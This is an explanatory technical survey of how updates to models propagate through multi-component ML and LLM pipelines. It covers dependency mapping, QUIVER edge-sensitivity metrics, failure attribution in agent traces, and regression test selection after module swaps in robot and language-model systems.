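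The claim also applies to some edges more than others. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* notes that some supply chains are closer to a salad, from which you can still pick out an ingredient. E and K are separable in this way, since engineers can inspect the vectors that pass between them and replace either model separately.

In December 2023, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed examples of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Stanford report recommended stopping distribution of models trained on the dataset where feasible. But no software recorded which models were derived from the dataset, so nobody could produce a full list of them.

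Dependencies can sometimes be mapped across companies. The 11,508 software packages came from many organisations, and package managers could trace them because each package publicly declares what it needs. Model developers may avoid such declarations because their data licences forbid disclosure, their training methods are trade secrets, or disclosure could expose them to legal claims. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that companies exchange signed statements about a model's origins that reveal only what the recipient needs. Existing formats for such statements don't fit models because they assume that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result.

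*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* argues that auditors should examine these connections directly, in addition to testing base models and finished applications. Its main example is an imaginary workplace support chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would not involve the database or the classifier. The example makes the argument plausible, but no experiment shows whether auditing connections finds more faults than existing audits do, or how much it would cost. Such an audit would also need a map of the connections across all the companies involved, which usually none of them has.

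### What a missing edge costs

The harm from an edge missing from the map depends on how many components an update reaches only through that edge. Without the edge from K to D, an update to E appears to reach four components instead of five. Without the edge from E to K, it appears to reach only S, because E affects K, R, F and D only through that edge.

An extra edge usually does less harm than a missing one. At worst, engineers test a component that the update could not have changed, so it makes sense to keep doubtful edges until somebody has checked them. Teams can also remove real dependencies that serve little purpose. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbering scheme and gives a model both the old and new numbers. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products, so it performs worse when somebody deletes the code that supplies them a year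 later. They recommend regularly retesting a model with one input left out at a time to find inputs it doesn't need.

Even a complete map shows only what an update could influence, so engineers still have to measure how much of a change each edge carries. An incomplete map leaves out some of what the update could influence, and the search results don't reveal the gap. When the search from K returns only R and F, the result looks the same whether D doesn't exist or nobody has recorded it.

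## How do you measure which paths carry a change?

The map of the mail system shows that an update to E could influence five other components, but not how much of the change each edge passes on. Engineers can measure this by recording every component's output and comparing runs in which an upstream output differs. QUIVER, Nilayam and Nayak's framework for language-model pipelines, uses such comparisons to assign numbers to edges and paths.

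### How different are two outputs?

Components return many kinds of output, so QUIVER uses a different distance for each kind:

| Output | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 0 if equal, 1 if not | "complaint" and "question": 1 |
| Number | difference divided by the larger number | 0.83 and 0.78: 0.06 |
| Set | 1 minus the shared items as a fraction of all distinct items | two sets of 20 documents with 15 in common: 1 − 15/25 = 0.4 |
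| Ordered list | edits needed to turn one list into the other, scaled by length | one of ten entries replaced: 0.1 |
| Text | 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors | identical texts: 0 |

For an output with several fields, QUIVER takes a weighted average of the fields' distances. Suppose the mail company's summariser returns a label, a summary and a note for its developers. An update changes the label, which counts as a distance of 1, moves the summary by 0.05 and leaves the note unchanged. With equal weights, the overall distance is (1 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.35. Nilayam and Nayak suggest doubling the weight of fields that decide what runs next and ignoring fields that no component reads, which gives (2 × 1 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.68, but they weighted all fields equally in their experiments.

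### What an edge passes on

The *edge sensitivity* is the average ratio of the downstream change to the upstream change. Suppose the summary changes by 0.10 for each of five messages, and the replies written from those summaries change by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.48. The ratios are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.8, which average 1.2. QUIVER calls an edge with an average above 1 an *amplifier* and one below 1 an *absorber*. This edge is an amplifier, even though it dampened four of the five changes.

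The *occurrence-lift* measures how much more likely a downstream change becomes when the upstream output changes, regardless of the size of the changes. If the reply changes for 90% of the messages whose summary changed and 60% of those whose summary didn't, the lift is 0.30.

Replies can change even when the summary doesn't, because language models vary from run to run. This happens even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of one coding agent at this setting typically diverged at the 32nd token. Such small differences could grow into quite different approaches to the task. QUIVER therefore also measures each component's *noise floor*, the average distance between its outputs when the whole pipeline receives the same input twice.

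### Watching the pipeline or disturbing it

Engineers can collect the pairs of runs in two ways. In an *observational* study, they run the same input several times and use the natural variation between runs. This takes little work and can use ordinary traffic, but two components may change together because a third influences both. In an *interventional* study, they deliberately alter one output, keep the other inputs fixed and rerun everything downstream. This isolates the effect of the change, but it requires more runs and control over the pipeline.

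Edge sensitivity is defined by comparing runs that differ in a single input, so measuring it properly requires an intervention, but most of the published figures come from observation. Nilayam and Nayak recommend a regression to separate the influence of several upstream components, but acknowledge that it can be biased when those components all respond to something unmeasured, such as a feature of the user's question.

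They tested QUIVER on three pipelines:

- The first is the company pipeline from the earlier prompt-change experiment, with its rewriter and planner. Its retrieval step is called discovery. A signal-analysis model also labels each question (as small talk, for example), and a composer writes the answer.
- The second, also a company's, gives each message to a fast and a slow language model and picks a winner. Simple messages take a short path. The others go through company search, a reranker and a generator.
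- The third is public and answers questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require facts from more than one document. It writes a query, retrieves documents, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers.

For the first and third pipelines, they ran 500 questions three times each. They also made 3,183 comparisons in the first pipeline after deliberately altering an upstream output. For the second pipeline, they replayed 1,497 requests from real traffic. Altogether they collected more than 8,200 traces and compared more than 32,000 pairs. These totals overstate the independent evidence, because three quarters of the pairs come from the second pipeline, where each trace appears in 33 pairs on average and there were only 209 distinct messages.

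### Reading the numbers

These are the observational results for the first pipeline:

| Edge | Mean sensitivity | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewriter → discovery | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| rewriter → planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| signal analysis → planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| discovery → planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| discovery → composer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
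| planner → composer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

The lift of 0.994 means that the retrieved documents changed almost every time the rewritten query did, and almost never otherwise. Two edges count as amplifiers even though their medians are well below 1, much like the five replies above. On these edges, 52% to 65% of the changes shrank, while 12% to 23% grew by more than half, in the worst case about sevenfold.

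The edge from signal analysis to the planner is harder to interpret. Its sensitivity is high (0.857) and its lift is close to zero (0.041), which Nilayam and Nayak take to mean that changes seldom get through but have a strong effect when they do. The counts suggest that much of the sensitivity may instead be the planner's other variation, divided by small changes in the signal. The planner's output changed in roughly 63% of all pairs, so the lift means that it changed about 67% of the time when the signal had changed and 63% when it hadn't.

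A clearer case is the public pipeline's edge from the first query to the second. The second query changed by 0.28 on average even when the first stayed the same, and by about 0.32 when the first changed. Most of that variation would have occurred anyway, so the edge's sensitivity of 3.23 overstates how strongly the first query affects the second. By contrast, the documents from the first retrieval never changed when the first query stayed the same, so the sensitivity of 1.37 for the edge from that query to the retrieval does reflect changes passed on from the query.

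### When paths split and rejoin

To estimate the effect along a path, QUIVER multiplies the edge sensitivities, much as the first-order formula multiplies Jacobians. From the rewriter through discovery and the planner to the composer, the result is

1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 = 0.356.

Comparing the rewriter's changes with the composer's directly gives 0.366, a difference of less than 3%. Nilayam and Nayak conclude that interactions between the components are negligible in this pipeline. But the rewriter can also influence the composer by two shorter routes:

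| Route from rewriter to composer | Product |
|---|---|
| through discovery and the planner | 0.356 |
| through discovery only | 1.128 × 0.313 = 0.353 |
| through the planner only | 0.297 × 1.069 = 0.317 |

If the three routes carried separate effects that all pushed in the same direction, the total would be about 1.03. If the effects were independent, QUIVER's square-root formula for merging branches would give about 0.59. The measured total is close to what each route supposedly carries alone.

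The three products probably count much of the same change. In the runs behind the rewriter → planner figure of 0.297, the retrieved documents could change too, so the figure already includes any change that reached the planner through discovery. By multiplication, the path through discovery alone should carry 1.128 × 0.295 = 0.333, which is more than the measured total of 0.297. So when paths rejoin, you can't tell from one path's product how much that path carries, even if the product happens to match the overall effect. Nilayam and Nayak say that the close match supports multiplication along a sequence, not the formula for merging branches.

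Engineers could measure each route's effect separately by giving the planner the new query with the old documents, then the old query with the new documents. In the earlier priority-score example, this kind of test would reveal the two effects, −0.030 and +0.024, that almost cancelled.

Signal analysis provides a fairer check of the multiplication, because it has only one measured route to the composer. Its product is 0.857 × 1.069 = 0.916, about 4% above the measured 0.879. The public pipeline does much worse. Multiplying along its sequence of five steps gives

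1.369 × 0.823 × 1.049 × 0.282 = 0.333,

but the measured sensitivity from the first query to the answer is 1.189. The paper calls this pipeline a strict chain, yet its results also list edges that skip steps. Going straight from the second query to the answer gives 3.230 × 0.698 = 2.25, nearly twice the measured effect. Depending on the path, the product is much too low or much too high.

### Which components would the numbers tell you to test?

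QUIVER uses path products to define an *impact set*, the components to test after an update. A downstream component belongs to this set if at least one path to it has a product above a chosen cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the rewriter's impact set includes discovery, at 1.128, but not the planner, whose largest product is 0.333, or the composer, at 0.356. Yet swapping the rewriter's prompt changed the pipeline's path in 37.5% of comparisons on questions close to a branching decision, and testing only discovery would have missed all of these changes. The planner's output typically moved by only about 0.01.

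The distance of 0.01 is oddly small. The planner's test data cover about six fields, so with equal weights, one changed category would add about 0.17. The engineers probably gave the category very little weight or left it out. If they had used the recommended double weight for such fields, the change would have stood out. Some of the insensitivity therefore comes from how they measured distance.

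QUIVER measures changes of path separately, using a *bifurcation threshold*, the smallest change in a component's output that sends the pipeline down a different route. Nilayam and Nayak estimate that the rewriter's threshold is about 0.25. It could be lower, because their prompt swaps mostly changed the query by around 0.7 and seldom by less than 0.4. Their example of a changed route starts with a query change of only 0.225.

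For pipelines with loops, the paper adds a rule that engineers should also test components in the loop when an update moves an upstream output past its threshold. The prompt swaps went well past the 0.25 threshold, so this rule would have added the planner to the impact set. The thresholds make the impact set much safer, but estimating them takes deliberate perturbations because ordinary traffic may never come near them.

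The rate of changed paths doesn't show how far each component's output moved. When Nilayam and Nayak altered the message-type label, the path changed in 36.5% of comparisons, almost the same rate as for prompt swaps. The planner's output moved by about 0.27 and the composer's by 0.53, and only these separate distances distinguish the label change from a prompt swap.

The framework also gives each edge a *drift budget*, the amount of upstream change a team accepts before it retests the consumer. Suppose replies to the same message normally differ by 0.12, and the team wants to retest once at least half of the replies move by more than that. If 30% of replies move that much when the summary moves by more than 0.10, and 50% when it moves by more than 0.20, the budget is 0.20. An update that moves summaries by 0.15 wouldn't trigger a test, although it could still affect a sizeable minority of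 replies. Nilayam and Nayak report that the budgets in their pipelines ranged from zero to effectively unlimited, but they don't publish any of the values.

A low mean sensitivity is therefore a poor reason to skip a test. An edge that dampens every change slightly can have the same mean as one that usually blocks changes but occasionally passes on a huge one. You also can't tell from the mean whether a changed category sent the work elsewhere, which of several rejoining paths mattered, or whether the new output was better or worse.

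Engineers can still use the numbers to decide where to look. In the second pipeline, the reranker had a noise floor of 0.538, about twice that of any other component, while its edge to the generator had a sensitivity of only 0.341. This suggested that the reranker added a lot of variation for little benefit. The team tried the pipeline without it, found no loss of quality and removed it permanently. Nilayam and Nayak report that answers became better and more consistent, but give no figures.

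### Test data that no longer match

A component's own test is informative only if its inputs resemble what upstream components really produce. To check this for the first pipeline, Nilayam and Nayak compared each component's actual outputs with the reference outputs in its test data:

| Component | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Signal analysis | 0.047 |
| Planner | 0.347 |
| Rewriter | 0.646 |
| Composer | 0.696 |
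| Discovery | 0.900 |

The gap averages 0.527 overall but varies widely, even within a single component. In the planner's output, it was 0.03 to 0.16 for fields that choose the next step and 0.48 to 0.93 for fields that only supply context. A gap matters most where the edge to the next component is sensitive, because testing that component on unrealistic inputs is then most likely to give misleading results.

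These gaps aren't error rates, because the composer can write a good reply in different words from the reference and still have a high gap. Discovery's gap can also be high because it retrieves many documents, while its reference set lists only the relevant ones. The framework defines the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how two probability distributions differ, but the published values are average distances from the reference outputs.

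The comparison did uncover a real fault that the end-to-end test hadn't revealed. Someone had raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 20 without updating the test data, so the reference sets covered at most half of what the pipeline now retrieved. The mismatch affected tests of discovery, the planner and the composer.

### Prompt changes are not retraining

The main limit of the QUIVER experiments is that Nilayam and Nayak changed prompts and overwrote fields, but never retrained a model. A retrained rewriter might change every query slightly, or leave most alone and change a few completely, and either pattern could differ from the effect of a new prompt. A light fine-tune might also change outputs much less than the prompt swaps did, and the experiments provide little data on changes that small. Swapping in retrained modules would directly test whether the results hold for retraining.

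The estimates also hold only near the current configuration. In the public pipeline, Nilayam and Nayak replaced ColBERTv2, a trained retriever, with BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Three of the ten measured relations switched between amplifier and absorber. For example, the sensitivity of the second query to the first retrieval rose from 0.823 to 1.175. All three had been fairly close to 1, and the strongest amplifiers and absorbers did not switch. Still, Nilayam and Nayak advise measuring again after any large change to a model, prompt or index. A large update can therefore invalidate the estimates a team would use to predict its effects.

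### Working back from a failure

A team often sees a bad result first and then has to find the component that caused it. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) describes a method that compares *execution traces*, records of which components ran on an input and what each produced. Engineers alter the input in a way that shouldn't matter, for example by adding fog to a photograph, and check whether each component still behaves consistently, so they don't need to know the correct answers.

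Their main test system inspects railways from a moving vehicle. A detector looks for objects in each image, and when it finds certain signs or signals it calls one of five classifiers, for instance to read a speed limit. SETA works as follows:

1. Run the system on the original image and on the altered one, and match the components in the two traces.
2. Check each component. The detector may lose objects in the fog but must not report new ones. The boxes around the remaining objects must overlap the old boxes by more than 90%, with the same labels. A classifier must return the same label as before.
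3. Count the case as a system failure if any component fails a check.
4. Work out the share of system failures in which each component failed, then scale these shares so that they add up to 1.

If the detector failed in 80 of 100 system failures and the speed-sign classifier in 40, their shares are 0.80 and 0.40. Scaled to sum to 1, their scores are 0.67 and 0.33. The algorithm also adds a point against a component that ran in only one of the two traces.

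Chowdhury and D'Souza altered images from a public railway dataset with simulated weather, blur and noise. Only two of the five classifiers ran. The detector had the highest score for all ten listed alterations. In fog, for example, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. These can't be scaled scores, because they add up to 0.85 in fog, 1.05 under changed brightness and only about 0.10 under one kind of noise. They look more like error rates. The detector also has more chances to fail, because it runs on every image and has more checks to pass.

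The other two test systems don't involve chains of models. One combines three independent image classifiers, and SETA estimated their accuracy to within two percentage points. It identified a small custom network as the worst, but another network was slightly less accurate (79.84% versus 80.00%). The other system reads text in photographs. On the seven published examples, an average of 61% of the alterations changed the text by at most two character edits.

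SETA's definition of failure is a more serious problem. The system fails whenever any component fails a check, so a component's failure always coincides with a system failure, even if it didn't affect the final result. The scores can also point to the wrong component. If fog makes the detector draw a slightly different box, the classifier receives a different part of the image and may fail as a result, but SETA counts that failure against both. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause. They also didn't plant a known fault to test whether SETA would find it. Engineers could investigate an update by comparing traces from the old and new versions on the same input, but this use of SETA is untested.

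### Telling a cause from a coincidence

A dependency map can reduce the risk of blaming a component that may only have passed on its parent's fault. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used a language model to score each step of an agent's work. When a failing step had failing parents, the method traced the failure to the parent with the lowest score. On 150 traces checked by experts, it identified the root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same scoring without the map. The experts agreed with each other in 81% of cases. When Guo and colleagues replaced the blamed output with a correct one in 30 traces, later steps improved in 26.

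Places where several failing branches met accounted for 41% of the method's wrong answers, so rejoining paths cause errors here too. Guo and colleagues also simulated six kinds of update in three workflows. The method detected 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct. But the updates included a reworded prompt and a discontinued tool, so the result is weak evidence about retrained models in particular.

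Locating the exact step is harder in less orderly systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Given only the traces and the correct answer to the task, the best method identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the traces included only each component's outputs, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. An earlier benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, also used logs without inputs, and its best results were 53.5% and 14.2%. A team that wants to trace failures should therefore record every component's inputs as well as its outputs. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised its step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

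Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading finished traces can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They recommend restoring the system to an earlier moment, changing only the suspected cause and letting the system continue from there. For example, to find out whether E′ caused a bad reply, the mail company could restore that request, substitute the old vector and see whether the reply improves. Because one rerun might differ by chance, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step repeatedly and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. The evidence for this method so far comes only from synthetic test cases with known causes.

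A restored system can also behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script in place of a language model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original. A team should therefore first restore and rerun a request without changing anything, so that it doesn't mistake a restoration error for an effect of the update.

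## Which combinations need testing again after an update?

A *composition* is a set of component versions working together on a task, such as version 3 of the embedding model with version 5 of the complaint classifier. If a library holds four versions of each of four components, there are 4⁴ = 256 compositions. A new version of one component adds 4³ = 64 more, and running each of those on 100 tasks takes 6,400 runs. Teams therefore want to know which compositions they can leave untested.

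The cautious choice is to retest everything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, fixed set of important cases and running all of them whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. This is practical for one application, but may not be for a library with hundreds of compositions.

### How ordinary software selects its tests

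Programmers also need to limit retesting, and they usually do it with *regression test selection*, which means running only the tests that a change could affect. Suppose one test of a tax program uses only the income code, another uses only the deductions code, and a third produces a whole tax return. If a programmer edits the deductions code, the income test's result can't change, so only the other two tests need to be run.

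Selection tools find these connections by analysing the code or monitoring it as it runs. *An approach for Test Impact Analysis on the Integration Level* (2022) describes the traditional technique, which compares the control-flow graphs (maps of the order in which a program can execute its statements) of the old and new programs. For Java, *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) names STARTS, which works out dependencies from the code, and Ekstazi, which records what each test uses as it runs.

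A selection method is *safe* if it never skips a test that the change would cause to fail, even if it runs some unnecessary tests. The trade-off is the same as in mapping dependencies. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) notes that analysing the code is safe but often selects too many tests, while relying on recordings can be unsafe.

Methods that predict which tests will fail are not guaranteed to pick the right tests, even for ordinary code. Some coding agents use a language model to choose the tests related to an edit. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), these agents can miss a regression if the model leaves out a relevant test, or reject a correct edit if the model picks an irrelevant one.

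### Changed weights select nothing or everything

*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies an Ekstazi-style selector to 48 updates to trained robot controllers. The selector chose no tests when it tracked source code, because every version of a controller came from identical training code. Tracking the files of learned weights instead made it choose every test, because retraining always changes those files.

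Tracking the weight files is safe but doesn't reduce the number of tests. A reachability search on a dependency map doesn't either, because it finds every composition that contains the updated component without showing which ones will get worse. To run fewer tests, a team has to predict the effect of the new weights. Because the prediction can be wrong, the team also has to measure the method's safety by counting how many harmful updates it lets through.

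### Swapping robot skills one at a time

Qin and colleagues measured this in simulation. In their main task, a two-armed robot puts a peg into a hole. They divided the task into four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place) and gave each phase its own neural network, or module. They trained four versions of each module, changing only the random seed. The four training runs are called A, B, C and D here.

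Their *paired swap protocol* measures the effect of one update:

1. Take a composition whose four modules all come from one run, such as A.
2. Replace the module for one phase with the version from another run.
3. Run the old and new compositions from the same 100 starting positions.
4. Subtract the old success rate from the new one.

Using the same starting positions prevents an easier set of positions from making one composition look better.

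Qin and colleagues also tested each of the 16 modules alone, by letting it control the robot for the whole task. D's reach module succeeded in 88% of episodes. No other module exceeded 32%, and half were at 5% or below. They call the outstanding module *dominant*. The table shows what happened when they swapped reach modules, with the original compositions on the diagonal.

| Run that supplied the other three modules | Reach from A | Reach from B | Reach from C | Reach from D |
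|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 13% | 28% | 68% |
| B | 29% | 19% | 48% | 74% |
| C | 8% | 0% | 31% | 77% |
| D | 17% | 12% | 40% | 71% |
| None (reach module alone) | 5% | 3% | 27% | 88% |

Swapping D's reach module into another composition raised its success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points. Swapping it out of D's own composition lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. Reach modules that scored higher alone also had higher average success rates in compositions. Swaps mattered much less in the other three phases, where no module was strong. Within each of those phases, the modules' average success rates differed by at most 16 points, compared with about 62 points for reach.

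### Why the average showed no effect

The 12 reach swaps changed the success rate by an average of 34 points in either direction, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the net change averaged 0.25 points. A statistical test found no sign of an average effect (p = 0.90).

The gains and losses cancel largely because Qin and colleagues swapped every pair of versions in both directions. If success depended only on the reach module, the gain from replacing A's with D's would equal the loss from the reverse swap, so the average change would be zero however much the modules differed. The p-value is therefore weak evidence about real updates, where a team usually replaces an old version with one it expects to be better.

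The average change in success rate across compositions can hide damage, just as a model's accuracy can hide negative flips. If an update raises the success rate of ten compositions by 50 percentage points and lowers that of ten others by 50, the average change is zero even though half the compositions are much worse.

### Does the module's own quality explain the effect?

The four reach modules came from different training runs, so something about run D other than the module's skill might have mattered. To check, Qin and colleagues blended D's reach module with each of the others:

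blended weights = (1 − α) × other module's weights + α × D's weights

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gave 33 blends across the three pairs. Each blend ran for 30 episodes alone and 30 inside a composition. Blends with α near 0.5 failed almost completely, because averaging two separately trained networks seldom produces a working one. The compositions failed and recovered at the same values of α as the blends alone, and the correlation between the two success rates was 0.94.

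This is good evidence that the composition's success follows the module's ability rather than the run it came from. But because many blends score close to zero, the high correlation mostly shows that the test alone can distinguish a working module from a broken one. It is weaker evidence that the test can distinguish a module that scores 27% from one that scores 32%.

Qin and colleagues repeated the swaps on a door-opening task, with 30 episodes per composition. One grasp module succeeded 73% of the time alone, while the other three stayed at or below 3%. Replacing composition B's grasp module with the strong one raised its success rate from 0% to 83%. When they instead gave it a place module that scored 80% alone, it still failed every time, because the place module acts last and the robot never got far enough for it to help.

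They conclude that a strong module improves a composition only if it lies on the *critical path*, meaning that it acts early enough to decide whether the task succeeds. The same is true in the mail system, where a better reply model can't help a customer whose message the system has already answered with a help article.

The door result depends on a single composition. Two of the other three compositions already succeeded at least 90% of the time, and the success rate of the last didn't follow the quality of its grasp module. The result also shows a weakness of testing modules alone, because the other three modules in composition B each scored 0% that way but opened the door in most episodes when combined with the strong grasp module.

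How differently the modules behave might be a predictor that takes less work to measure. Qin and colleagues measured the average distance between each reach module's actions and those of the other three versions. The dominant module ranked third of four, and the most unusual was B's, which almost always failed, so the most unusual module can't be assumed to be the best. Like edge sensitivity, this distance measures the size of a difference but not whether it is an improvement. The experiment doesn't settle whether a team could safely skip testing when the old and new versions behave almost alike.

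### The Hybrid Selector

Qin and colleagues combine the single-module test with composition tests in a procedure they call the *Hybrid Selector*. A team chooses a margin of m percentage points and handles each update as follows:

1. Look up how often the old module and the new one succeed alone.
2. If the two rates differ by at least m points, trust them. Accept the update if the new module is at most 5 points worse, and otherwise reject it.
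3. If they differ by less than m points, run the whole composition with the new module. Accept the update if the composition's success rate falls by at most 5 points, and otherwise reject it.

Suppose m is 10. Replacing C's reach module with D's raises the module's success rate alone from 27% to 88%, so the selector accepts the update without testing the composition. B's and C's lift modules both score 0% alone, so replacing one with the other requires a composition test. In that test, the composition's success rate falls from 37% to 8%, so the selector rejects the update. The procedure never tests a composition when m is 0 and always does when m is very large.

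For the peg task, Qin and colleagues compared these decisions with reference labels for 48 updates, 12 in each phase. They labeled an update good if the composition's measured success rate rose, and harmful if it fell or stayed the same.

| Method | Compositions tested | Agreement with the label | Harmful updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 0 | 50% | 24 of 48 (50%) |
| Single-module test | 0 | 75% | 11 of 48 (22.92%) |
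| Hybrid Selector, m = 10 | 24 | 81.25% | 9 of 48 (18.75%) |
| Hybrid Selector, m = 20 | 32 | 77.08% | 11 of 48 (22.92%) |
| Test every composition | 48 | 75% | 12 of 48 (25%) |

Testing every composition appears to be worse than testing half of them, and no better than testing none.

### How full retesting can score only 75%

Updates are labelled harmful if the success rate falls at all, but every method that runs tests uses the same measurements and tolerates a fall of up to 5 points. In 11 of the 48 updates, the success rate fell by 1 to 5 points, and in one it stayed the same. Full retesting accepted all 12, which count as mistakes under the label, and agreed with the label on the other 36. Its score of 75% therefore reflects the tolerance Qin and colleagues chose, and isn't evidence that composition tests give wrong answers.

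The study's tables also show that the Hybrid Selector gained its advantage on the three updates where its decisions differed from those of full retesting. These updates lowered the success rate by 2, 3 and 4 points. The new modules performed much worse alone, so the selector rejected them without a composition test.

A fall of 3 points may not be real, because repeated measurements of the same composition differed by as much as 18 points. Composition B, with none of its modules swapped, had success rates of 19%, 36%, 37% and 28% in the four phases, although the 100 starting positions were the same each time.

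Comparing each method's decisions with those of full retesting is more informative. The Hybrid Selector made the same decision as full retesting on 45 of the 48 updates, with half as many composition tests. The single-module test made the same decision on 40. It also accepted three updates that lowered the measured success rate by 15, 20 and 29 points. All three replaced B's lift module, and the old and new modules all scored between 0% and 6% alone, so those scores gave almost no basis for choosing between them. The Hybrid Selector tested those compositions and rejected the updates. However, the 37% it used as the starting point was the highest of composition B's four readings, so the true falls may have been smaller.

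The ranking of the methods also depends on how many episodes each test uses. With 30 episodes instead of 100, full retesting agreed with the label 85.4% of the time, the Hybrid Selector 75.0% and the single-module test 64.6%. Each episode then accounts for 3.3 points of the success rate, so fewer measured drops are within the tolerance.

In another check by Qin and colleagues, no method was clearly best. They gave the methods half of the 100 episodes and computed the label from the other half, then swapped the halves. The Hybrid Selector scored 68.8% and 77.1%, the single-module test 70.8% and 72.9%, and full retesting 64.6% and 75.0%.

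### What the robot study leaves open

Qin and colleagues report "no detectable difference" between the single-module test and full retesting. Only one of the two methods matched the label on eight of the 48 updates, and each did so on four. Even a seven-to-one split would have given p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study could therefore have missed a substantial difference, and they acknowledge that it could detect only large ones. The Hybrid Selector's lead over full retesting is just as uncertain (p = 0.25). The selector's strongest statistical result is against a method that tests the same number of compositions but picks them at random. That method averaged 75.1% and reached 81.25% or more in only 3.9% of simulated trials. The 48 updates also reuse the same 16 modules, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

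The "half the cost" figure leaves out the single-module tests, each of which took 100 episodes, as many as a composition test. Full retesting ran 48 composition tests, while the Hybrid Selector needed 24 composition tests and 16 module tests, or 40 in total. With the module tests included, the saving falls from a half to a sixth. The saving grows when many compositions use the same module, because one module test then provides evidence about all of them. If only one composition uses a module, a team might as well test the composition.

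A harder limit is that each module has to be able to attempt the whole task alone. D's reach module was in effect a controller for the entire task. It succeeded in 88% of episodes by itself, while the best composition in the study's tables for this task succeeded in 83%. Most components can't be tested this way. The embedding model E can't handle a complaint by itself, so its owners would need some other test, and a component's own test can be misleading, as it was for the disparity model in the driving experiment. Even on the robot tasks, the single-module test often couldn't distinguish between the modules. Of the seven tasks Qin and colleagues tried, there were four in which every module scored 0% alone and another in which every module scored 100%.

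Finally, the "updates" were separate training runs from new random starts. Qin and colleagues expect fine-tuning to cause smoother changes. If so, more pairs of modules would fall within the margin, and the Hybrid Selector would have to test more compositions.

### Swapping models in language-model pipelines

The closest experiments on language models swap whole models without retraining any. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which one model plans the work and another carries it out. They tried all 16 pairings of four models on five sets of tasks. They compared each mixed pair with splitting the tasks between two single-model teams, one for each model in the pair, at the same total cost.

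On software repairs, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above this baseline. With the roles reversed, the same models scored 8 points below it. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below it. The pairing hardly mattered on questions about financial documents, where the four models were about equally good. Similarly, swaps had no effect on the robot task where every module scored 100%. A model's overall score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular team will do after an upgrade.

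The role that limits a team's performance also varies. In *PEAR* (2025), a team with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner achieved only about 30% with either of two executors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that the planner's error rate was the best predictor of failure. Both results fit the critical-path condition. But Jiang and colleagues found that the executor was the bottleneck in some kinds of task, so developers can't assume that the earliest component matters most.

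Testing changes separately can overestimate their combined effect. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured improvements to document-search pipelines one at a time and then combined them. Based on the separate results, three changes to the search step should together have improved a standard ranking score by 47%, but the pipeline with all three improved it by only 17%. Levy and colleagues suspect that the changes partly did the same job. For example, a reranker already removes many of the irrelevant documents that another change would have kept out. The combined pipeline also differed from the starting point in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

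For faithfulness (how well the retrieved documents support the answer), separate tests predicted a 28% gain, and the best pipeline gained 32%. Levy and colleagues had declared in advance that they would look for interactions explaining at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but found none. Separate tests may therefore be adequate for one measure of a pipeline and misleading for another.

The same update can also raise or lower a system's score depending on a setting elsewhere. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical question-answering system built by their company, TietAI. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.1 Pro as its reasoning model lowered the score by 1.65 points when the system received only the user's last message, but raised it when the system received the whole conversation. The loss is smaller than the score's sampling error of about 2.3 points, so the reversal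 is only suggestive. The prompt can matter too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of models that judge search results, and found that updates lost many more correct answers with a prompt that required several steps than with a simpler one.

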